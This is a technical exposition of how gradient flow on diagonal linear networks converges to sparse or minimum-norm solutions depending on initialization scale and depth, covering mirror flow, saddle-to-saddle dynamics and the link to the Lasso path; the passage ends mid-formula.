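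## A two-layer diagonal network trained by gradient flow

In a diagonal network, the factor multiplying each coordinate's gradient grows with the size of its coefficient, which favours sparse solutions. By contrast, a constant preconditioner cannot adapt to an unknown support, and AdaGrad and Adam slow down the coordinates with the largest gradients. The end point of gradient flow on a diagonal network can be described exactly.

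The network is $\beta = u\odot u - v\odot v$, and every entry of $u$ and $v$ starts at $\alpha$. Woodworth and colleagues use a difference of squares because it can take either sign and because it lets the network start at $\beta = 0$ with non-zero weights. If the weights started at zero, their gradients would be zero too, and gradient flow would never change them.

### From weights to coefficients

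By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $2u\odot g$ in $u$ and $-2v\odot g$ in $v$, so gradient flow follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2\,u\odot g, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = 2\,v\odot g.$$

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to itself. Write $G(t) = \int_0^t g\,ds$ for the accumulated gradient. Then, with exponentials taken coordinate by coordinate,

$$u = \alpha\,e^{-2G}, \qquad v = \alpha\,e^{2G}, \qquad \beta = \alpha^2\big(e^{-4G} - e^{4G}\big) = -2\alpha^2\sinh(4G).$$

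The product $u\odot v$ keeps its initial value $\alpha^2$ throughout training. Since $(u_i^2+v_i^2)^2 = (u_i^2-v_i^2)^2 + 4u_i^2v_i^2$, the sum of squares is $\sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4}$. Differentiating $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -4\,(u\odot u + v\odot v)\odot g = -4\sqrt{\beta^2 + 4\alpha^4}\,\odot g.$$

This is a diagonal preconditioner that speeds up already large coordinates. Every factor starts at $8\alpha^2$, and once $|\beta_i|$ is much larger than $\alpha^2$ the factor is about $4|\beta_i|$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a coefficient of size 1 responds to its gradient 5,000 times as strongly as one still at zero. With $\alpha = 1$, it responds only 12 per cent more strongly.

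### The hyperbolic entropy

The factor on coordinate $i$ depends only on $\beta_i$, so the flow is a mirror flow. Its potential has second derivative $1/\big(4\sqrt{\beta_i^2+4\alpha^4}\big)$ in each coordinate. Integrating once gives $\tfrac14\operatorname{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$, and integrating again gives

$$R_\alpha(\beta) = \frac14\sum_i\left[\beta_i\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\Big(\frac{\beta_i}{2\alpha^2}\Big) - \sqrt{\beta_i^2 + 4\alpha^4} + 2\alpha^2\right].$$

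Up to constants, this is the hyperbolic entropy that *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent* (Ghai, Hazan and Singer, 2019) introduced for online learning. Its gradient is zero at $\beta = 0$, where training starts, so the flow ends at the interpolator with the smallest $R_\alpha$. Woodworth and colleagues proved this assuming that the flow reaches an interpolator. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved the convergence too, for any positive starting weights and a broad class of losses.

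For large $\alpha$, every $\beta_i/\alpha^2$ is small and the potential is nearly quadratic:

$$R_\alpha(\beta) \approx \frac{\|\beta\|_2^2}{16\,\alpha^2}.$$

For small $\alpha$, the arcsinh becomes a logarithm:

$$4R_\alpha(\beta) \approx 2\log\frac1\alpha\,\|\beta\|_1 + \sum_i\big(|\beta_i|\log|\beta_i| - |\beta_i|\big).$$

The flow therefore tends to the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator as $\alpha\to\infty$ and to the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator as $\alpha\to0$, if that one is unique.

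In the running example, $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, the accumulated gradient is always a multiple of $(1,2)$. Gradient flow therefore ends at $2\alpha^2(\sinh s, \sinh 2s)$, where $s$ is the value for which this point satisfies the equation. The last column shows how much the preconditioner's factor on each coordinate has grown since the start.

| $\alpha$ | End point | $\ell_1$ norm | Growth of the two factors |
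|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.394, 0.803)$ | 1.197 | 1.02 and 1.08 |
| 0.1 | $(0.097, 0.952)$ | 1.048 | 4.9 and 48 |
| 0.01 | $(0.010, 0.995)$ | 1.005 | 50 and 4,975 |

At $\alpha = 1$, both factors barely change, and the run ends near $(0.4, 0.8)$, the endpoint of plain gradient flow. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the second coordinate ends a hundred times as large as the first, which stays near zero.

Woodworth and colleagues call these two behaviours the kernel regime and the rich regime. The name "kernel" refers to the tangent kernel,

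$$K(x,x') = \sum_i 4(u_i^2+v_i^2)\,x_i x'_i,$$

which measures how much a small training step on input $x$ changes the prediction at $x'$. In the kernel regime it hardly moves from its initial value $8\alpha^2\langle x,x'\rangle$, so training acts like a linear method with fixed features. In the rich regime the kernel changes with the data and comes to give most weight to the features with large coefficients.

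### How small α has to be

Let $M$ be the smallest $\ell_1$ norm of any interpolator. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the flow's end point has $\ell_1$ norm at most $(1+\delta)M$ if

$$\alpha \le \min\Big\{\big(2(1+\delta)M\big)^{-\frac{2+\delta}{2\delta}},\ e^{-d/(\delta M)}\Big\}.$$

The second term is exponentially small in $d/\delta$. The kernel regime is much easier to reach, because an $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt\delta$ brings the squared $\ell_2$ norm within a factor $1+\delta$ of its minimum.

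For the running example, with $d = 2$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first guarantee requires $\alpha \le e^{-40}$, about $4\times10^{-18}$, but the table shows that $\alpha = 0.1$ is small enough. The guarantee is stricter than this example needs because it depends on the data only through $d$ and $M$, so it must also cover data sets on which two features are almost equally good.

To see the effect of such near-ties, replace the equation by $\beta_1 + c\,\beta_2 = c$ with $c > 1$. The minimum-$\ell_1$ solution is still $(0,1)$. For small $\alpha$ the end point satisfies $\beta_1 \approx \alpha^2e^{s}$ and $\beta_2 \approx \alpha^2e^{cs}$, and eliminating $s$ gives

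$$\beta_1 \approx \alpha^{\,2-2/c}\,\beta_2^{1/c}.$$

For $c = 2$ the unwanted coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$. For $c = 1.1$ it shrinks only like $\alpha^{0.18}$, so $\alpha = 0.01$ gives $(0.318, 0.711)$, and getting $\beta_1$ below 0.01 requires an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-11}$. This solution is far from sparse although its $\ell_1$ norm is only 3 per cent above the minimum, so a small excess in $\ell_1$ norm is weak evidence about the support when features are nearly tied.

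A second result of Woodworth and colleagues explains why the potential itself approaches the $\ell_1$ norm so slowly. By the small-$\alpha$ formula, a coefficient of size $b$ adds about $\log(b/\alpha^2) - 1$ to $4R_\alpha$ per unit of $\ell_1$ norm. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, this is 26.6 for a vector with a single entry of 1 and 22.0 for a vector with 10,000 entries of 0.01. Per unit of $\ell_1$ norm, the potential is therefore still about a fifth higher for the sparse vector. Woodworth and colleagues prove that a relative gap of at least $\delta$ remains whenever $\alpha \ge d^{-1/4-1/(8\delta)}$ and $d$ is not too small. This lemma compares values of the potential on chosen vectors, so it does not show that a typical data set needs such a small $\alpha$.

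### Sample size and the largest usable α

Woodworth and colleagues tested how $\alpha$ affects prediction on a sparse regression problem. The inputs were independent standard Gaussians, the target had $r$ non-zero coefficients, each equal to $1/\sqrt r$, and the labels had noise of variance 0.01. They trained the two-layer network to zero training error from different values of $\alpha$ and measured the population error.

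The error tended to fall as $\alpha$ decreased, as expected, because the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution needs far fewer examples than the minimum-$\ell_2$ solution when the target is sparse. They then found the largest $\alpha$ that achieved a population error of 0.025 at each sample size, where predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 1. Near the smallest sample size at which the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution reached 0.025, $\alpha$ had to be extremely small. With only slightly more examples, a much larger $\alpha$ was enough.

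More data can thus make up for a larger $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ slows training because $u = v = 0$ is a saddle point, and the closer the weights start to it, the longer they take to leave. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the best choice is the largest $\alpha$ that still gives good predictions. Their non-linear networks behaved similarly at standard initial scales.

### Unequal starting weights

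Suppose the weights start at $u_i = v_i = \alpha w_i$, with a fixed positive $w_i$ for each coordinate. The derivation goes through with $\alpha^2w_i^2$ in place of $\alpha^2$. For large $\alpha$ the potential becomes proportional to $\sum_i\beta_i^2/w_i^2$, which is the potential of a constant preconditioner with $P_i = w_i^2$. For small $\alpha$ the leading term of $4R_\alpha$ is

$$\sum_i\Big(2\log\frac1\alpha - 2\log w_i\Big)|\beta_i|.$$

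As $\alpha \to 0$ the first logarithm dominates, and the limit is the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm whatever the $w_i$ are.

In the running example, the weights $w = (2,1)$ favour the wrong coordinate. At $\alpha = 1$ the flow ends at $(0.996, 0.502)$, close to the $(1, 0.5)$ that the constant preconditioner $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ gives. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it ends at $(0.040, 0.980)$. The first coefficient is four times as large as with equal weights, but it still goes to zero in proportion to $\alpha$.

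If $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at different values, $\beta_i$ does not start at zero. Li and colleagues show that the product of the two starting values then replaces $\alpha^2$, and the potential gains a term linear in $\beta_i$.

A different imbalance can arise between layers. Squaring a weight amounts to giving two layers identical weights. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, instead trained the layers separately, with

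$$\beta = a_+\odot b_+ - a_-\odot b_-.$$

Let both $a$'s start at $a_0$ and both $b$'s at $b_0$ in every coordinate. The flow is still an ordinary mirror flow with the hyperbolic entropy, but $a_0^2 + b_0^2$ replaces $2\alpha^2$. The entropy's scale therefore depends on the size of the initial weights, not on the products $a_0b_0$ that make up the coefficients.

Two networks whose products both start at 0.0001 can then end at different solutions. If $a_0 = b_0 = 0.01$, the running example ends at $(0.010, 0.995)$ as before. If $a_0 = 1$ and $b_0 = 0.0001$, the network acts as if $\alpha$ were 0.71 and ends at $(0.379, 0.811)$, close to the minimum-$\ell_2$ solution. Azulay and colleagues conclude that balanced layers reach the rich regime sooner as the overall scale shrinks.

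Width has a similar effect. Woodworth and colleagues gave every input its own group of $k$ hidden units, with independent Gaussian weights of variance $\alpha^2$ in both layers. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so each coefficient starts with a magnitude of only about $\alpha^2\sqrt k$. The squared weights add up, however, and in the limit of large $k$ the network has the hyperbolic entropy with $k\alpha^2$ in place of $2\alpha^2$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k\alpha^2 = 1$, and the running example should again end near $(0.379, 0.811)$. A wider network needs initial weights much smaller than $1/\sqrt k$ to stay in the rich regime.

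### More than two layers

For depth $L \ge 3$, Woodworth and colleagues set $\beta = u^L - v^L$, with powers taken coordinate by coordinate. The equation $du/dt = -L\,u^{L-1}\odot g$ has the solution

$$u = \big(\alpha^{2-L} + L(L-2)\,G\big)^{-1/(L-2)},$$

and $v$ has the same form with a minus sign before $L(L-2)\,G$. Setting $z = -\alpha^{L-2}L(L-2)\,G$ gives

$$\beta = \alpha^L h_L(z), \qquad h_L(z) = (1-z)^{-\frac{L}{L-2}} - (1+z)^{-\frac{L}{L-2}}.$$

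The weights stay positive and finite, so every $z_i$ lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$. The gradient of the potential is proportional to $z$, so the flow minimises the sum over coordinates of the integral of the inverse function $h_L^{-1}$. As $\alpha\to0$, $z_i$ tends to $1$ for a positive coefficient and to $-1$ for a negative one. These are the derivatives of $|\beta_i|$, so the limit is again the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator. For large $\alpha$, the flow again selects the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator.

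An explicit penalty of $\|u\|_2^2 + \|v\|_2^2$ on the weights favours sparsity more strongly than $\ell_1$ when $L \ge 3$, because minimising it for a given $\beta$ gives $\sum_i|\beta_i|^{2/L}$. Gradient flow without a penalty does not gain this stronger preference from depth.

Depth changes how quickly the solution approaches its limit as $\alpha$ shrinks. For a positive coefficient, $1 - z_i$ is about $\alpha^{L-2}\beta_i^{-(L-2)/L}$, a power of $\alpha$. In the two-layer network the corresponding error is $\log\beta_i/(2\log\alpha)$, which shrinks far more slowly. A polynomially small $\alpha$ is therefore enough with three or more layers. In simulations by Woodworth and colleagues, deeper networks recovered the sparse target from larger initial scales, even when scale was measured by $\alpha^L$ instead of $\alpha$ to account for depth.

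For the near-tied equation $\beta_1 + 1.1\,\beta_2 = 1.1$, bringing $\beta_1$ below 0.01 requires $\alpha \approx 10^{-11}$ with two layers but only $\alpha \approx 0.024$ with three.

But the larger $\alpha$ does not make training faster here. The time to leave the neighbourhood of zero grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ with two layers and like $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ with $L > 2$ layers. For the two values just given, treating the gradient as constant until the second coefficient becomes large, the escape takes about 10.5 units of time with two layers and 11.5 with three. The practical gain from depth in this case is avoiding weights of $10^{-11}$.

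### Why the nearest weights are not the answer

Plain gradient flow on $\beta$ ends at the interpolator nearest to its start, but Woodworth and colleagues show that the network does not, in general, end at the weights nearest to their initial values among all those that fit the data. The nearest-weights solution matches the network's solution in the limits of very large and very small $\alpha$. The two differ in between, and the nearest-weights solution approaches the $\ell_1$ solution at a polynomial rate as $\alpha$ shrinks.

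Comparing the two formulas makes the difference visible. Minimising the squared distance from the start, subject to $X\beta = y$, gives

$$u_i = \frac{\alpha}{1-\mu_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{\alpha}{1+\mu_i}, \qquad \mu = X^\top\nu,$$

for some vector $\nu$. The product $u_iv_i$ is then $\alpha^2/(1-\mu_i^2)$. Gradient flow keeps that product at exactly $\alpha^2$, so it cannot reach these weights unless $\mu_i = 0$.

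At $\alpha = 0.01$ in the running example, the nearest solution gives $\beta \approx (0.0003, 0.9998)$, while gradient flow gives $(0.010, 0.995)$. The flow drives $v_2$ down to about 0.0001, while the nearest solution leaves it at about 0.005. Gradient flow always moves in the direction of steepest descent, but its path curves and does not end at the nearest solution.

### Exponentiated gradient

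Online learning had arrived at the same mathematics from another direction. The exponentiated gradient algorithm, due to Kivinen and Warmuth, keeps positive weights $p$ and multiplies them at each step:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t\odot e^{-\eta g_t}.$$

This is mirror descent with the ordinary entropy as its potential. *Group Entropies and Mirror Duality* (2026) cites earlier results that it converges faster than gradient descent when the target is sparse. In its continuous version, mirror flow, every coefficient moves at a speed proportional to its size. Gradient flow on $\beta = u\odot u$ produces the same flow, up to a constant factor in time.

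Multiplication by a positive number cannot change a sign. The standard remedy keeps two positive copies, $p$ and $q$, applies the opposite factor to $q$, and predicts with $p - q$. Ghai and colleagues wanted a direct update for signed coefficients. With $\kappa > 0$ as the parameter of their entropy, it is

$$\beta_{t+1} = \kappa\sinh\!\Big(\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{\beta_t}{\kappa} - \eta g_t\Big).$$

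If both copies start at $\kappa/2$, their product stays at $\kappa^2/4$ and the two methods coincide. The diagonal network corresponds to $p = u\odot u$, $q = v\odot v$ and $\kappa = 2\alpha^2$. With a finite step, gradient descent on the network multiplies $u\odot u$ by $(1-2\eta g)^2$ instead of $e^{-4\eta g}$. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) points out that it therefore matches the exponentiated update only to first order.

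Ghai and colleagues also give a guarantee that depends on $\kappa$ much more mildly than the interpolation theorem depends on $\alpha$. They study regret, the learner's total loss over $T$ rounds minus that of the best fixed coefficients. For $\kappa \le 1$, a suitable step size, coefficients confined to the unit $\ell_1$ ball and gradient entries of at most $G_\infty$, the regret is at most

$$3\,G_\infty\sqrt{T\,(1+\kappa d)\log(3/\kappa)}.$$

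Choosing $\kappa = 1/d$ makes this $3G_\infty\sqrt{2T\log(3d)}$, so the number of features enters only through a logarithm. The corresponding $\alpha$ is $1/\sqrt{2d}$, or about 0.007 for 10,000 features. The low regret shows that a network can benefit from the $\ell_1$ geometry without an exponentially small initialization, but it does not imply that a run trained to zero loss ends at a sparse interpolator.

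### Which networks follow a mirror flow

Amid and Warmuth (2020) had linked reparametrised gradient flow to mirror flow, assuming that all weights giving the same $\beta$ also give the same preconditioner, and had asked which mirror flows can arise this way. Li and colleagues answered that question and gave a general condition under which a reparametrised gradient flow is a mirror flow.

Let the weights $w$ produce the coefficients $\beta = F(w)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$. Gradient flow on $w$ moves the coefficients by

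$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = -JJ^\top g.$$

The flow of $\beta$ is a mirror flow only if $JJ^\top$ equals the inverse Hessian of one fixed potential at every point of the path. This can fail if the flow can reach the same $\beta$ with different weights that give different values of $JJ^\top$. Even when $JJ^\top$ depends only on $\beta$, its inverse may not be the Hessian of any function.

Li and colleagues call a parametrisation commuting if the order of two moves never matters. Moving the weights along the gradient of $\beta_i$ for some time, and then along the gradient of $\beta_j$, must lead to the same place as the reverse order. For smooth $F$ this means

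$$\nabla^2F_j\,\nabla F_i = \nabla^2F_i\,\nabla F_j \qquad\text{for all } i, j.$$

Suppose this equation holds, $J$ has full rank, and a technical condition is satisfied. Then the weights at any time depend only on the accumulated gradient, not on the order in which the gradients arrived. The flow is then a mirror flow, and its potential depends on the parametrisation and the starting weights but not on the data. Diagonal networks satisfy the equation because no two coefficients share a weight, which makes both sides zero.

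In *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks*, Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues (2024) applied this theorem to a single product of $L$ separately trained layers, $\beta = u^1\odot\cdots\odot u^L$. Here $\beta$ follows a mirror flow if, in each coordinate, one layer's starting weight is strictly smaller in magnitude than all the others. Random starting weights satisfy this condition with probability one, but equal ones do not. The condition matters because gradient flow preserves the differences between the squared weights in a coordinate, so only the smallest weight can cross zero and change the coefficient's sign.

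Matrix factorisation fails the commuting condition. If $U = (a, b)^\top$, the matrix $UU^\top$ has entries $a^2$ and $ab$, which share the weight $a$. Their gradients are $(2a, 0)$ and $(b, a)$, and the two sides of the commuting equation are $(0, 2a)$ and $(2b, 0)$. Li and colleagues also prove that every mirror flow must satisfy a slightly weaker condition. Matrix factorisation violates this condition too, so no potential can describe it for all losses and starting points. Conversely, they show that every mirror flow with a smooth potential of the usual kind comes from gradient flow on some parametrisation. The proof shows that the parametrisation exists but gives no practical way to construct it.

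Fully connected linear networks need another method. With one hidden unit, $\beta = b\,a$, where $a$ is a vector and $b$ is a number. The preconditioner is then $b^2I + aa^\top$, and its inverse is not the second derivative of any potential. Azulay and colleagues multiply the equation of motion by a positive function of $\beta$, which changes the flow's speed but not its path or end point. With the right function, a potential exists. This potential is a function of the Euclidean length of $\beta$ plus a linear term that the starting weights determine.

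For two-layer fully connected networks, they prove that the flow approaches the minimum-$\ell_2$ interpolator as the initial weights go to zero, whereas a diagonal network would approach the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator. Small initial weights and a product of layers are therefore not enough to produce sparsity. In the network with one hidden unit, the term $aa^\top$ speeds up movement along the current direction of $\beta$, whether or not that direction lies along a coordinate axis. The diagonal network favours sparse solutions because each coordinate has its own weights and speeds up independently of the others.

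## Very small initial weights and early stopping

Each coordinate of a diagonal network speeds up separately, so a very small $\alpha$ affects the order in which coordinates are learned as well as the end point. The flow stays near one sparse vector, moves quickly to another and stays there for a while, repeating this until it reaches the minimum-$\ell_1$ interpolator. If the targets are noisy, an earlier vector on this path may predict better than the last one.

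### Why coordinates switch on one after another

At the start $\beta$ is almost zero, so the gradient stays close to $-X^\top y$ and each weight grows or shrinks exponentially at a constant rate. Let $c_i$ be the $i$-th entry of $X^\top y$. If $c_i$ is positive, then $u_i^2 \approx \alpha^2e^{4c_it}$, and if it is negative, $v_i^2$ grows in the same way. Either one reaches order one at about

$$t \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2|c_i|}.$$

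Shrinking $\alpha$ multiplies all these waits by the same factor, so the gaps between them grow too. For small enough $\alpha$, the fastest coordinate finishes growing while the others are still negligible.

It helps to measure time in units that grow with the wait, and to record how far each coordinate has come:

$$\tau = \frac{2t}{\log(1/\alpha)}, \qquad s_i(\tau) = -\int_0^\tau g_i\,d\tau'.$$

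The exact solution $\beta = -2\alpha^2\sinh(4G)$ then gives $|\beta_i| \approx \alpha^{2(1-|s_i|)}$ when $0 < |s_i| < 1$. A coordinate therefore stays close to zero until $s_i$ reaches $1$ or $-1$, and then grows to a noticeable size with the same sign as $s_i$.

In the running example, $X^\top y = (2,4)$, so the second coordinate switches on at $\tau = 1/4$ and fits the equation by itself. The gradient then vanishes, so $s_1$ stops at $1/2$ and the first coefficient stays at about $\alpha$. This matches the value of 0.010 that gradient flow reached for $\alpha = 0.01$.

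Once a coordinate is active, its preconditioner factor is about $4|\beta_i|$, which no longer depends on $\alpha$. The coordinate settles in a time $t$ that stays bounded as $\alpha\to0$, so the change looks like a jump on the $\tau$ scale.

Between jumps, the weights sit near saddle points of the loss, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero but some direction still leads downhill. At these points, the flow equations for $u$ and $v$ imply that every coordinate has either $\beta_i = 0$ or $g_i = 0$, so $\beta$ is the least-squares fit on its support. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that every critical point of the network's loss is either such a saddle or a global minimum.

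### The saddle-to-saddle algorithm

They also give an algorithm that computes the whole path in the limit $\alpha\to0$. In the notation used here it runs as follows.

1. Start with $\beta = 0$, $s = 0$ and $\tau = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ at $\beta$. If it is zero, stop.
3. Find the smallest $\Delta > 0$ at which some coordinate of $s - \Delta g$ with $g_i \ne 0$ reaches $1$ or $-1$.
4. Add $\Delta$ to $\tau$ and replace $s$ by $s - \Delta g$.
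5. Replace $\beta$ by the minimiser of the loss under sign constraints: $\beta_i \ge 0$ where $s_i = 1$, $\beta_i \le 0$ where $s_i = -1$, and $\beta_i = 0$ everywhere else. Go back to step 2.

The data need only satisfy a general-position condition, which holds with probability one when the features come from a continuous distribution. Under this condition, the minimiser in step 5 is unique, the loss falls at every jump, and the algorithm stops at the minimum-$\ell_1$ solution after at most $2^d$ rounds. After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that the algorithm was already known in compressed sensing as the adaptive inverse scale space method.

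Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, work through an example in which a coordinate switches off again. Without a fourth feature that stays at zero throughout, it is

$$\beta_1 + 0.7\,\beta_2 = 1, \qquad 0.5\,\beta_1 + 0.1\,\beta_2 + 0.7\,\beta_3 = 0.$$

| Jump at $\tau$ | $s$ at the jump | New $\beta$ | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
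| 0 (start) | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0.5 |
| 1 | $(1, 0.7, 0)$ | $(0.8, 0, 0)$ | 0.1 |
| 4 | $(1, 1, -0.84)$ | $(0, 1.4, 0)$ | 0.01 |
| 5.63 | $(0.918, 1, -1)$ | $(0, 1.429, -0.204)$ | 0 |

At $\tau = 4$ the first two coordinates can both move, and the best fit using only them would be $(-0.4, 2, 0)$. But the first coefficient cannot become negative yet. It is positive, so $u_1$ is large, and because $u_1v_1 = \alpha^2$, $v_1$ is tiny and would take a long time to grow. The coefficient therefore drops to zero and stays there.

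A coefficient that has returned to zero can also become nonzero again with the opposite sign. In a two-dimensional example of Pesme and Flammarion, the solution is $(-0.2, 2)$ and $X^\top X$ has rows $(1, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.1)$. The flow jumps to $(0.2, 0)$ at $\tau = 5$, to $(0, 1.6)$ at $\tau = 6.7$, and to the solution at $\tau = 23.3$. The last jump comes late because $s_1$ must first move from $1$ to $-1$.

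The vector $s$ makes this path different from a greedy search. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy method, adds the feature most correlated with the current residual and then refits. In the three-variable example, it would add the third feature after the first, because the gradient's magnitude is $0.28$ for the third feature and $0.10$ for the second. It would end at $(1, 0, -0.714)$, with an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.71. Gradient flow instead activates the second feature, which had already covered 70 per cent of its distance during the first wait, and ends with a norm of 1.63. Saddle-to-saddle training is commonly described as the weights leaving each saddle along the direction of most negative curvature. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this would amount to the greedy method, so the description cannot be right here.

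The path is simpler when the target has $r$ non-zero coefficients of clearly different sizes and $X$ has the restricted isometry property, meaning that every small set of columns is nearly orthonormal after division by $\sqrt n$. The algorithm then takes exactly $r$ rounds. If the loss is averaged over the examples, coordinate $i$ switches on near $\tau = 1/|\beta^\ast_i|$, so the largest coefficients come first, and no coordinate switches off. This result does not cover targets with equal coefficients.

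A real run may need a very small $\alpha$ to look like this. Pesme and Flammarion prove convergence away from the jump times but give no rate, and in their experiments the agreement worsened after each saddle. The example suggests why. Its first coordinate stops at $s_1 = 0.918$, so the coefficient that should be zero shrinks only like $\alpha^{0.163}$. With the constant computed from the hyperbolic entropy, this coefficient is about $3.7\,\alpha^{0.163}$, which falls below 0.01 only when $\alpha$ is below roughly $10^{-16}$. Pesme and Flammarion used $\alpha = 10^{-120}$ for their main illustration, and Zhao and colleagues started from $10^{-60}$ and computed with 200 decimal digits.

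### Deeper networks and the modified ℓ1 norm

Zhao and colleagues extend the algorithm to products of $L \ge 3$ separately trained layers, and to two-layer networks with more general formulas for each coefficient. They describe each wait as a distance divided by a speed. The speed is still the size of the gradient, while the distance depends on the coordinate's starting weights and can differ between the two signs.

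For three layers, $\beta_i = a_ib_ic_i$, let the weights start at $\alpha$ times fixed numbers $(a_0, b_0, c_0)$, with $c_0$ the smallest in magnitude and $a_0b_0 > 0$. Gradient flow preserves $a^2 - c^2$ and $b^2 - c^2$, so $c$ alone determines the other two. The time until the coefficient becomes large and positive is $t^+/(\alpha\,|g_i|)$, where

$$t^+ = \int_{c_0}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{\sqrt{x^2 + a_0^2 - c_0^2}\,\sqrt{x^2 + b_0^2 - c_0^2}}.$$

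For a negative coefficient, the integral runs from $-\infty$ to $c_0$ and gives $t^-$. The algorithm then needs one change: coordinate $i$ switches on when $s_i$ reaches $t_i^+$ or $-t_i^-$ instead of $\pm1$. It ends at the interpolator that minimises

$$\sum_i\big(t_i^+\,\beta_i^+ + t_i^-\,\beta_i^-\big),$$

where $\beta_i^+$ and $\beta_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of $\beta_i$. This is the modified $\ell_1$ norm. It charges each coefficient in proportion to the distance it had to travel.

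With starting proportions $(2, 2, 1)$, the integrals are $t^+ = 0.605$ and $t^- = 1.209$, so a negative coefficient is penalized exactly twice as much as a positive one of the same magnitude. With $c_0 = 0$ the two integrals are equal, and if all coordinates also start alike, the penalty reduces to the ordinary $\ell_1$ norm.

These penalties can change which features the network selects. In the three-variable example, halving the penalty on $\beta_1$ moves the solution from $(0, 1.429, -0.204)$ to $(1, 0, -0.714)$. The two solutions are equally sparse but have different supports. In another experiment, multiplying one coordinate's starting weights by five made it switch on first, ahead of features that fitted the data better.

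Multiplying a coordinate's starting weights by $w_i$ has no effect in a two-layer network in the limit $\alpha\to0$, but with three layers it divides the coordinate's distance by $w_i$, however small $\alpha$ is. The general two-layer class includes formulas such as $\beta_i = a\tanh a - (e^b - 1)^2$, which behaves like $a^2 - b^2$ near zero. Up to sign, $t_i^+$ and $t_i^-$ are the inverses of the formula's largest and smallest curvatures at zero. Only these curvatures matter in the limit, because a coordinate stays near zero for almost all of its waiting time.

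### Training time as an inverse penalty

The Lasso, the standard method for sparse regression, minimises $L(\beta) + \lambda\|\beta\|_1$. Its regularisation path is continuous, while the limiting training path jumps. Berthier (2026), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, shows that the two still correspond if one averages the training path over time:

$$\bar\beta(\tau) = \frac1\tau\int_0^\tau\beta(\tau')\,d\tau', \qquad \lambda = \frac1\tau.$$

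For the squared loss, the gradient is affine in $\beta$, so $s(\tau)$ equals $-\tau$ times the gradient at the average $\bar\beta(\tau)$. This average therefore solves the Lasso with $\lambda = 1/\tau$ if $s_i(\tau)$ is $1$ where $\bar\beta_i(\tau)$ is positive, $-1$ where it is negative, and between $-1$ and $1$ where it is zero. The training path guarantees $s_i(\tau) = \pm1$, with the matching sign, only for coordinates that are currently nonzero. The average also includes coordinates that were nonzero earlier, so it fails to solve the Lasso when one of them has returned to zero and its $s_i$ has moved away from $\pm1$.

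Berthier's exact theorem rules this out with a condition on the Lasso path. Let $\beta^{\mathrm{lasso}}(\mu)$ be the solution for $\lambda = 1/\mu$. If every coordinate of $\mu\,\beta^{\mathrm{lasso}}(\mu)$ is monotone in $\mu$, the Lasso objective at $\bar\beta(\tau)$ tends to its minimum as $\alpha\to0$, for every $\tau$. Without monotonicity, the excess over the minimum is at most

$$C\left(\frac{\sqrt{D(\tau)}}{\tau} + \frac{D(\tau)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

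where $D(\tau)$ adds up how far the coordinates of $\mu\,\beta^{\mathrm{lasso}}(\mu)$ have moved back towards zero, and $C$ depends on the problem. In 1,000 random problems with three equations and four unknowns, the condition held 76 per cent of the time. The relative excess stayed below 0.04 in the instances he plotted, and was about ten times smaller in the monotone ones.

The three-variable example violates the condition. The Lasso also activates the first feature at $\mu = 1$ and the second at $\mu = 4$, but it removes the first only gradually, by $\mu = 10$. At $\mu = 10$, the Lasso solution is $(0, 1.2, 0)$, while the averaged training path is at $(0.24, 0.85, -0.09)$. The averaged path has the wrong support, but its Lasso objective is only 1.2 per cent above the minimum.

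Averaging also explains why the current coefficients differ from the Lasso's. With a single feature of unit length and least-squares coefficient $b > 0$, the Lasso returns $b - \lambda$. During training, the coefficient stays at zero until $\tau = 1/b$ and then jumps to $b$. After the jump, its average over training up to time $\tau$ is $b - 1/\tau$, which matches the Lasso with $\lambda = 1/\tau$. The average is smaller than $b$ because it includes the time spent at zero, whereas a run stopped after the jump returns $b$ without shrinkage.

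### What a small α costs in training time

*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) studies the same flow for random data when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. It uses dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics that replaces the $d$ interacting coefficients by one random process with the same distribution.

For small $\alpha$, training has two phases. In the search phase, whose length does not depend on $\alpha$, the loss barely changes while the coordinates begin to grow at different rates. In the descent phase, at times of order $\log(1/\alpha)$, the coordinates become active one after another. With unlimited data, a coefficient of true size $b$ becomes active after a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)/b$. If the loss includes an $\ell_2$ penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights, this time becomes proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)/(b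 - \lambda)$, and coefficients smaller than $\lambda$ never become active.

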